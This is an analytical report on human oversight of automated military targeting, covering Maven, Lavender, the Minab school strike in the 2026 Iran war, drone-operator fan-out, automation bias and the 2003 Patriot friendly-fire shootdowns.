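Other remarks by officers are mixed. C4ISRNET reports the claim that soldiers could complete one "target pass" in under a minute after several years of improvements. But in AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*, Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, graded the system a "C".

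Army leaders hoped that firing units would eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour with the system. Probasco's figure includes decisions to dismiss a target, though some later accounts report it as 1,000 strikes an hour. Twenty people doing nothing else would have 72 seconds for each decision, assuming each needed only one person. If each decision took half an hour, the goal would require 500 people working at once. It is therefore realistic only if most decisions are very easy or commanders accept very short checks.

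Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the work Maven does had previously taken eight or nine separate systems, and that people had moved detections between them by hand. By 2026 the Pentagon had decided to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the defence budget, according to CSET's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026).

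### Lavender and The Gospel

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call on Lavender, a system Israel used in its war in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target, mostly to make sure that the person was a man.

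The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine every target independently.

The Gospel, a different system, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. The military publicly described it in 2023 as a tool for producing targets quickly, so its existence and purpose are not in dispute.

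Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, states as fact that operators in Gaza took mere seconds to verify a target, but the 20-second figure is one officer's account of his own work. Several others also described hasty approvals to Abraham, though no outsider has seen records that would show how common they were. The military's reply describes what its procedures require, which can be accurate even if officers under pressure did not follow them.

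Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Checking each for half an hour takes 18,500 hours, or four weeks of work for about 116 analysts. Finding that many suitable analysts in wartime would be hard but not impossible for a large army, so if the officer's account is typical, the short checks were largely a choice.

Abraham's sources also said that a sample check had found Lavender right in about 90 per cent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Confirming that a target is a man would catch very few of those errors, because a man marked by mistake would also be confirmed.

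### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times reprinted, reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Hehir cites a joint American and Israeli claim of 4,000 targets in four days, more than in the first six months of the campaign against Islamic State.

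These totals come from the governments that did the bombing, and they don't show that software found the targets. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the US military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites came from a list that people had built over decades.

Maven clearly played a large part in handling that list. Officials told Bloomberg that in earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare proposed targets, including checking how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

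Accounts differ more about how US forces used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, within Maven. Albergotti writes that it scanned and summarised documents. Sources told Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that AI tools such as Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications.

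If a model reduces a forty-page file to half a page and leaves out a remark expressing doubt on page 31, an officer who reads only the summary won't learn of the doubt. Determining how often this happened would require the records of what Claude received and produced, which the Pentagon has not published.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". None of these accounts contradicts him about final approval, so people were in the loop. But a person can approve every strike and still depend on software for which targets come up, in what order and with what information. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made a similar point about approval and control.

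### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children were killed.

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Donald Trump said in July that people might never be able to say what happened. However, the physical evidence of US responsibility is strong. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and that the United States had not done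 everything feasible to verify the target. The finding is not a court verdict, and a White House spokeswoman dismissed it.

There is also good evidence of the basic error. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the US military still listed it as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. A picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. Officials told Bloomberg that an American analyst had noticed changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

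The New York Times found that targeting staff had used images about seven years old that did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. But the walls and markings were already visible in commercial images in 2019, seven years before the strike, so either the staff's images were somewhat older than that or someone misread them.

#### Whether AI played a part

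In March, Albergotti's sources, mainly former officials, blamed people. They argued that analysts had overlooked changes in the imagery and public information about the school, and that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake. An internet search might have prevented it. Software may not have helped, though, by Albergotti's account. His sources said that reviewers check targets in the last day or two before a strike and request a computer comparison of old and new images if they notice something odd. Without a recent image, they would have had little reason to request a comparison.

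According to Bloomberg's September account, however, officials involved in the Pentagon's own investigation said that some staff at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the attack, had relied too much on Maven. Those staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

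The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People had classified the school as a military site years earlier, and nothing published shows that AI did so. The site did come out of Maven as a recommended target for the first day, but it is unclear whether the software or the staff using it moved it up the list. Officials allege that people relied on the software for a check it was not performing. If they are right, the software worked as Palantir intended but still contributed to the strike because its users overestimated what it did. The allegation is plausible because the officials worked on the investigation, but they are unnamed and their report is still secret.

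A later change by Palantir supports part of it. According to a person familiar with the matter, the company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has already caught some. The check was evidently possible, but Maven apparently did not do it in that form before the strike.

The officials also blamed the pace of the campaign and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. The review was not required, and Bloomberg's sources could not say whether it would have caught the mistake. But at half an hour per target, ten people could review 1,000 targets in just over six working days, while one person would need about 62.

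The United States had those days, because the site had been on the list for years and could not move, and the United States chose when to start the war. So the Minab strike is weak evidence that people are too slow for modern targeting. Five minutes with a new photograph would probably have saved the school, though half an hour with an old one might not have.

It may remain uncertain for some time whether reliance on Maven made the difference. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials intended to withhold the investigation's findings until after the elections at the earliest, although a Pentagon official said the inquiry was still going on. Even a full report may not settle the question. When asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether they had involved AI at all, according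 to Hehir. Unless a headquarters records what its software recommended, what the reviewer opened and how long she looked, investigators have to rely on what people remember.

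## One operator supervising many machines

Extra staff can clear a backlog of targets, but many armed forces want each person to run more drones. Each drone needs people on the ground, often several, according to *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs*. DARPA started from at least one operator per aircraft, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations. In DARPA's CODE programme, one mission commander then supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials without communications or GPS.

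A person who steers one drone watches its video and corrects its course from second to second. A person who supervises twenty instead gives each a task, such as searching a particular street, and leaves the flying to software. The supervisor has to choose tasks, remember what each drone is doing and notice which one is in trouble. A supervisor who misreads a map can also send all twenty drones to the wrong street, where a pilot would send only one.

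### How many vehicles one person can run

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate the limit from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably when nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again. The fan-out is then:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

One operator can supervise six drones, a fan-out of six, if each drone can fly unattended for five minutes and then needs one minute of attention. While one drone flies alone, the operator can spend a minute on each of the other five before returning to it.

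That operator has no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Six of these drones would take all of an operator's time, five would take 83 per cent and four would take 67 per cent, so four is a more sensible limit.

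Neglect time is also hard to interpret. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time goes up even though it gets less done. The same robot can have quite different neglect times with different operators, because one who distrusts it steps in early and one who trusts it leaves it alone. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, criticises older models for not separating the robot's ability from the operator's behaviour, and finds their predictions too optimistic. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a replacement and reports that it is more accurate.

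The original formula also leaves out the time that drones spend waiting for help. Cummings and Mitchell add it to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

One minute of waiting cuts the fan-out in the example from six to 3.5, which means three drones in practice.

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. To compare the two, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them military, each run four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Unnoticed problems caused 63 per cent of the delay in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Some operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling, while others let one fly into a dangerous area. They were not doing anything else at the time, so having fewer drones might not have prevented these lapses.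 The reasons are covered later, in "Why people miss the errors of the machines they supervise".

Including the delays cut the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on which of four displays the operator used. Only three people used each display, so the experiment is weak evidence about which display is best, but the estimate fell with all four.

Even in the corrected formula, waiting time depends on the number of drones, so a delay measured with four drones is a poor estimate of the delay with eight. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many drones a particular operator can manage.

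### When every drone needs help at once

An average waiting time is useful if drones get into trouble at different moments, but jamming, bad weather or a change of orders can affect all of them at once.

Suppose six drones lose GPS at the same moment, and each will stray or crash unless the operator starts helping it within two minutes. An operator who needs one minute per drone will reach only three in time. The result would be the same if the drones could normally run unattended for an hour, even though the original formula gives a fan-out of 61 for that neglect time.

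Designers can make a neglected drone safe, for example by having it land or fly home when it loses contact. They can also let the operator send one instruction to the whole group.

### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

DARPA tested group instructions on a large scale in its OFFSET programme, which planned for swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots in cities. For the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, a team led by Raytheon BBN had a fleet of 183 small vehicles, 139 aerial and 44 ground, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). A "swarm commander" wearing a virtual reality headset directed them from a room with no view of the swarm.

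Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, answer their own question with "Yes!" The commander launched a plan that the team had written beforehand, then added tasks such as searching the outside of a building. Software could pick suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles planned their own routes and could call for a replacement when their batteries ran low. Adams compares the commander to a quarterback choosing and adjusting a play, in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*

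Fan-out arithmetic shows how much the commander depended on this software. If each of 100 vehicles needed a minute of attention in turn, each would have to operate alone for 99 minutes, but the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. The commander could keep up because one instruction sometimes covered many vehicles, at one point nearly 60, and the vehicles handled most routine problems themselves.

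To measure workload, the team fitted the commander with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software turned the readings into a score from 0 to 100 and counted 60 or more as overload. Of 12,181 usable scores from 12 shifts, 377 (about 3 per cent) counted as overload.

The share of scores showing overload was much higher on the day DARPA's guests came to watch, when the team wanted to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. It was 16 per cent in the first 35 minutes. The longest unbroken spell of overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds and came shortly after most of the guests had left. The commander was then trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many the simulated enemy had knocked out, and how many drones needed new batteries.

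These scores are fairly rough, and the true share of overload could be higher or lower than 3 per cent. Visual workload matters a great deal to someone watching dozens of icons, but an eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so the team used an average from an existing model. The noise meter kept failing, and the team filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings. Stress also raises heart rate and breathing, so the software may have counted some stress as work.

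The commanders' own ratings were mostly lower than the software's, and Adams says they told her they had never felt unable to continue. But there were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system. They also used its interface for three to eight hours in an ordinary week. A soldier with a few days' training might find the same swarm much harder to run.

The figure of 100 robots includes simulated vehicles. On the guests' day, the commander sent out 74 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the count reached 103 after the team added 30 simulated ones. The largest swarm of the exercise had 140 real and 60 simulated vehicles, but both commanders ran it together.

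Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* suggests savings for firefighting and parcel delivery. Those savings would be smaller than a ratio of 1 to 100 implies, at least with equipment like this, because other people ran the software that passed on the commander's instructions, watched for accidents and changed batteries. Someone also had to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to "revive" drones that the simulated enemy had knocked out.

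#### What the commander could supervise

The commander could send a group to a building, stop it, redirect it or call it home. The commander could also point at a vehicle's icon to see its battery level, radio link and current task. These controls work well for moving a swarm, and the trials are good evidence that a trained person can do it.

It was harder to keep track of what had happened to individual vehicles, which lost contact when buildings blocked the signal. The highest workload score on the guests' day came when the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were stuck over the launch area and whether returning vehicles had finished their tasks or been knocked out. At a less busy moment, the commander might have let the vehicles resolve more of these problems automatically.

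Robots can also be wrong about what they have found. In a DARPA tunnel-exploration competition, one team planned for its robots to work with very little human help. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) reports that during the first event the team's supervisor noticed the robots sometimes reported the wrong object or location. The supervisor's workload then rose substantially as the fleet grew, until the team improved the controls. A person can evidently catch such errors, but OFFSET's workload scores do not measure how many a person supervising a hundred robots would catch.

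### Fighter pilots with drones

A pilot directing a drone from the cockpit has much less attention to spare than a commander in a quiet room. Mobility Engineering Technology has reported on an F-22 pilot controlling a drone with a tablet. Armed forces hope such drones will accompany fighters as wingmen, but this pilot controlled only one, far fewer than a swarm would contain.

If flying and fighting take up 70 per cent of the pilot's time, 30 per cent is left for directing drones. Each drone in the earlier example needs a sixth of a person's time, or about 17 per cent, so the pilot can direct one but not quite two. An operator on the ground could in theory run six. The pilot's position is even worse than these figures suggest, because the drones are most likely to need new instructions during a fight, when the pilot is busiest. A useful trial of drone wingmen would therefore measure both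 how well the pilot flies and fights and whether the drones obey.

### Why Ukraine wants fewer operators per drone

Ukraine has more urgent reasons to change the ratio of operators to machines. One brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week as Russia's Rubicon drone unit attacked well behind the front, according to The Cipher Brief. Front-line units were at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and some were at 30. Attack drones can cost as little as $400, and Ukraine set aside $2.8 billion in 2025 to buy millions of them. Some of these figures come from units and officials in the middle of a war, but they make it plausible that Ukraine can replace drones faster than it can replace their operators.

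A shortage of operators is a direct reason to want more drones per operator. If a brigade loses 70 of its 100 operators, each of the remaining 30 must run more than three times as many drones to keep the same number in the air.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, wants to protect operators by moving them off the battlefield and, in the near term, letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country. According to the same article, armed Ukrainian ground robots controlled from safe locations held front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025 and needed reloading every 48 hours. Distance protects operators, but each can still steer only one machine at a time. Fedorov's ultimate aim is full autonomy, which would remove that limit.

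Jamming is a separate reason for autonomy, because it can cut a drone's radio link on the last stretch of an attack. The Cipher Brief reports that most systems use autonomy to guide the drone over this stretch, navigate through jamming, or avoid collisions, not to choose targets.

An operator of such a drone still finds the target, decides whether to attack it and chooses when to hand over to the software. If the link then fails, the operator cannot call the drone back, despite having been in the loop for the decision to attack. A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes 40 seconds to cover the last kilometre, and in that time a civilian car may pull up beside the target.

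Automating only the final approach also barely raises the number of drones one operator can supervise. A 15-minute flight might consist of 12 minutes of travel, 2 minutes of finding and choosing a target, and 1 minute of final approach. If only the approach is automatic, the drone has 1 minute of neglect time and 14 of interaction time, so the fan-out is about 1.07. If software also handles the travel, neglect time rises to 13 minutes, interaction time falls to 2, and the fan-out rises to 7.5. The operator still chooses every target, but has only about 2 minutes for each and no extra time for a doubtful one.

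### Supervising movement and supervising force

A ratio of drones to operators that works for moving the drones may be far too high if the operator must also approve their attacks. Suppose each drone needs one minute of attention after every five minutes on its own. Each then takes 10 minutes of the operator's time per hour, so one person can run at most six. If each drone also finds two possible targets an hour, and properly checking each target takes 5 minutes, that adds another 10 minutes per drone, and the operator can run only three.

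The difference is much larger for a swarm. One commander might direct the movements of 90 drones with a few group instructions. If the drones find possible targets at the same rate, they produce 180 an hour, which take 15 hours of work to check. The force therefore needs at least 15 reviewers besides the commander, and more if the targets arrive in bunches. With 16 people for 90 drones, the real ratio of people to drones is about 1 to 6.

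OFFSET largely left this work out. The "hostiles" and "non-combatants" at Fort Campbell were printed tags, and the robots identified each one by looking up its number in a table. They "neutralized" a hostile by Bluetooth. The commander saw the appropriate icon and didn't have to judge whether a man on a roof was holding a rifle or a broom. That was a reasonable way to test swarm control, but we can learn little from the workload scores about supervising real attacks.

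In the other OFFSET team's system, an operator could gesture on the map to order the swarm to deal with a threat. The software then chose the object nearest to the gesture, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). This is quick and probably harmless when the tags are well spaced, but on a crowded street, a gesture that is a few metres off could select a different person.

An operator who only has to veto attacks can still run out of time. In the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, each drone armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. If three drones reach their targets together, the operator has an average of 10 seconds for each, and the drones attack any target the operator doesn't get to. This version did best when Cummings and Mitchell included delays in the fan-out, but they didn't measure how many wrong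 shots the operators let through.

One decision can sometimes cover several drones. If ten drones are watching the same column of tanks, an officer may need only one careful look at the column and a quick check for anything else on the road, but ten drones over ten different houses need ten checks. A commander who wants a person to approve each attack should therefore estimate how many separate targets the drones will find in an hour, and send up only as many drones as the reviewers can keep up with.

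## Why people miss the errors of the machines they supervise

Reviewers can miss a machine's mistakes even when there are enough of them and each has enough time. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, operators were often doing nothing else when they failed to notice that a drone needed help. Such lapses have several causes, which need different remedies. Shorter watches help tired operators but not those who have never learned to question the display.

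### Watching for something that rarely happens

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps, and press a key whenever it made a double step. Within about half an hour they were missing noticeably more of the double steps, although these were no harder to see than before.

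Missile crews wait much longer for a target. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, about 60 Patriot batteries took part in the 30-day campaign in Iraq in 2003, and together they engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If every battery was on watch throughout, they engaged one missile for every 200 days a battery spent watching.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described a Patriot crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment, and John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, investigated. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) concludes that it is unrealistic to expect people who monitor automated systems to stay vigilant for long periods. Automation often gives them less to do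 but more indicators to watch.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Automation bias covers errors of omission, when a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when a person acts on the machine's bad advice. If officials are right that staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence about the school in Minab, those staff made an error of omission.

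People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the *Vincennes* as an example, though its crew seem to have overlooked the correct altitude reading more than they distrusted it.

Making a machine more accurate can make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. One likely reason is that checking a very accurate machine rarely turns up an error. If it makes one mistake in 1,000 recommendations and each check takes five minutes, a reviewer has to work about 83 hours to find one error, and few people would check the last hundred recommendations as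 carefully as the first.

### Losing the picture, then the skill

An operator who watches a computer classify aircraft can follow the screen without working out what each aircraft is, which an operator classifying by hand has to do continually. In Endsley's terms, the operator watching the computer still perceives the tracks but may no longer understand them or project what they will do.

Hawley reports considerable evidence that operators who supervise machines notice abnormal events later and take longer to respond correctly. He thinks Vane's "minute of panic" was the crew scrambling to catch up. If a crew has one minute to decide and spends 40 seconds catching up, it has 20 seconds left.

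Operators can also lose their skills over the years. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as one of the "ironies of automation". Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to handle whatever the machine cannot. Those are the hardest cases, and the operator is less prepared for them without the practice that routine work used to provide.

Patriot crews had a similar problem. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied". Yet ballistic missiles were far rarer in Iraq than coalition aircraft, which flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged.

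The causes included both automation and the Army's choice of what its crews should practise, though automation probably made that choice seem safer because the computer was supposed to tell aircraft and missiles apart. Simulators can restore some of the lost practice, but Hawley warns that it is difficult to train people for extreme situations, when they most need to intervene.

### How approval becomes routine

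Even a skilled and attentive officer may stop checking when recommendations arrive too quickly. Hill and Gerras (2024) compare this to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, she hides the ones she can't wrap. Her supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster. A commander can make the same mistake, because officers who approve everything on time appear to be coping.

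Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to take shortcuts, such as approving recommendations in bundles. If each recommendation has a 90 per cent chance of being right and the errors are unrelated, an officer who approves 20 with one click has an 88 per cent chance of approving at least one mistake.

This prediction is plausible, but the article does not measure how often officers behave this way. It relies on the psychology of people under pressure and on officers' accounts of Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

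Errors that get through may also stay hidden. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) points out that a headquarters may judge the effects of a strike using the same data systems that informed the decision. Suppose software mistakes a fuel truck for a missile launcher and later reports that the launcher has been destroyed. The reviewer will count the strike as a success and trust the software a little more next time. The paper calls this loss of doubt measurable but gives no measurements.

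### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Its system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming directly towards the battery. The system sent the aircraft an identification request but received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed, and killed both men on board.

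The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. That is still very short, though it is four times the 15 seconds that Cummings and colleagues allow for vetoing an automatic launch. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained its crews to fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

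There were also several faults that the crew could not have corrected in a minute:

- Engineers had based the computer's criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not on those Iraq was likely to have, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably because it lost power, and its crew did not know.
- The battery lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification signal.
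- Some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could see less of what was flying nearby and had to reach headquarters through another battery's radio.

Automation bias helps explain why the crew believed the display. But if they had doubted it, they would have had little to check it against and could only have waited. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but a real missile could have killed the crew while they waited.

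After this shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to intercept, the interceptor's seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the jet and killed the pilot.

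Nobody had deliberately approved that shot. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The launchers had been put on standby to give people more control, but as a result an ordinary order to get ready caused them to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and a product of hindsight, since in both incidents the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

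#### Two ways to count the errors

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine did any damage. But the board also found that the identification system worked very poorly, that air defence systems shared too little information, and that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

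Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements were against friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives this as an error rate of 18 per cent. The rate is only about one in 20,000 when measured against 41,000 sorties. Both figures are correct, but a crew deciding whether to fire needs the rate per engagement.

Suppose the system mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for an attacking missile. Over 41,000 flights, it will raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Almost a third of its alarms will therefore be false. A crew that knows only that the system is right on 9,999 of every 10,000 friendly flights will trust each alarm far too much.

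Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Hawley found that this information did not reach operators' training, which consisted largely of rote drills, and that the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. He blames "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate what they can and leave people the remaining tasks without finding out whether people can do them.

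Hawley had warned of such problems in a 1992 paper, which makes his explanation more credible than one thought up afterwards, though he is also judging his own prediction. In 2017 he wrote that the Army had added exercises based on the shootdowns and taught crews to question the system. But training was not substantially longer, and similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when crews met situations they had not practised.

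### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Two shootdowns are too few to show how often people accept bad advice. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

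People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time, and more often when the adviser was supposedly well tested. They followed the human more than the AI when both were supposedly well tested, but followed the AI more when both were still in testing.

The 23 per cent includes changes from wrong answers to right ones, so it doesn't measure bias. The participants also did little better than chance in the practice rounds, which had no time limit. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, or 53 per cent, when guessing would give 50. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to listen to any adviser who might know better.

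Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer (summary tables) | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer (main text) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
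| After "extensively tested" advice (main text) | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| After "still in testing" advice (main text) | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets switched a little more than half as often as the public in both the summary tables and the main text, although the two give different rates. In the easier rounds, where people could work out the right answer from the picture, the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to this bias, and suggest that military education and experience with AI may help.

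Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. People who are usually right have less reason to change an answer, whatever they think of AI. The switching rates are not adjusted for this difference. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets who were invited completed it.

Kahn and colleagues also credit the cadets with paying more attention to how well tested the adviser was. That is sensible in real life, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right, because the researchers randomly chose whether its advice was correct. The result shows that cadets respond to a claim about testing, perhaps even a salesman's, but not that they can tell good advice from bad.

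The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it provides little evidence about how people perform during a long watch or with a queue of 200 targets. It best supports the narrower claim that people who are good at a task are less easily persuaded to abandon a correct answer. That is a reason for a headquarters to maintain its reviewers' own skills.

Questions about attitudes are even less informative, because an officer can sincerely hold cautious views about AI and still approve a bad recommendation at the end of a shift. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Lushenko and Sparrow in which military respondents trusted AI in theory but held conservative views on how to use and oversee it. Similarly, the cadets were more excited about AI than the public was, but more of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than people.

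Algorithms may also change how people see those affected by a decision. Hill and Gerras mention research by Shane Schweitzer and others, in which people who thought an algorithm had selected job applicants judged those applicants to be less human. Hiring is very different from targeting, but a similar effect would make it easier to approve a strike without looking closely.

### How much a reviewer adds

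Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the errors lets 50 through, while one who catches a tenth lets 90 through. The good recommendations each reviewer rejects also matter, as in the earlier example of the officer who checked 100 strikes.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Errors let through | Good recommendations rejected | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
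| Checks properly | 50 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Approves nearly everything | 10 | 90 | 9 | 19 |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 10 | 90 | 90 | 100 |

The first reviewer is worth having if letting an error through does at least nine-tenths as much harm as rejecting a good recommendation. The same is true of the second reviewer, but he prevents only a fifth as many errors. The third rejects nine good recommendations for every error she catches, so she is worth having only if letting an error through does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a good recommendation.

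A commander who looks only at the number of rejections cannot tell the first reviewer from the third, because both reject about a tenth of the recommendations they see and appear to be thinking for themselves. To tell them apart, someone has to find out which of the rejected recommendations were wrong.

Automation bias can also cancel an improvement in the machine. Suppose engineers reduce its errors from 100 to 60, and the reviewer, seeing fewer mistakes, now catches only a tenth of them instead of half. The force then acts on 54 wrong recommendations instead of 50. If the engineers had reduced the errors to 20, only 18 would get through at the same low catch rate. Whether the overall result gets better or worse depends on how much the machine has improved and how much the reviewer's catch rate has fallen.

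### Delegating more or reviewing properly

Hill and Gerras conclude from these problems that human approval at high speed will be an illusion. They agree that people and machines have different strengths, but reject the usual argument for keeping people involved, which is that the two together should therefore do better than either alone. They think weapons that can make lethal decisions on their own are probably inevitable. They also suggest that an AI designed to take account of risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person advised by an AI.

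A good operator and a good machine can work badly together, but an operator's failure to catch errors does not make the machine reliable. In both Patriot incidents, the computer made the first mistake. Had the Army removed the crew before the Tornado appeared, the system would still have misclassified the aircraft, and nobody would have been there to question the classification.

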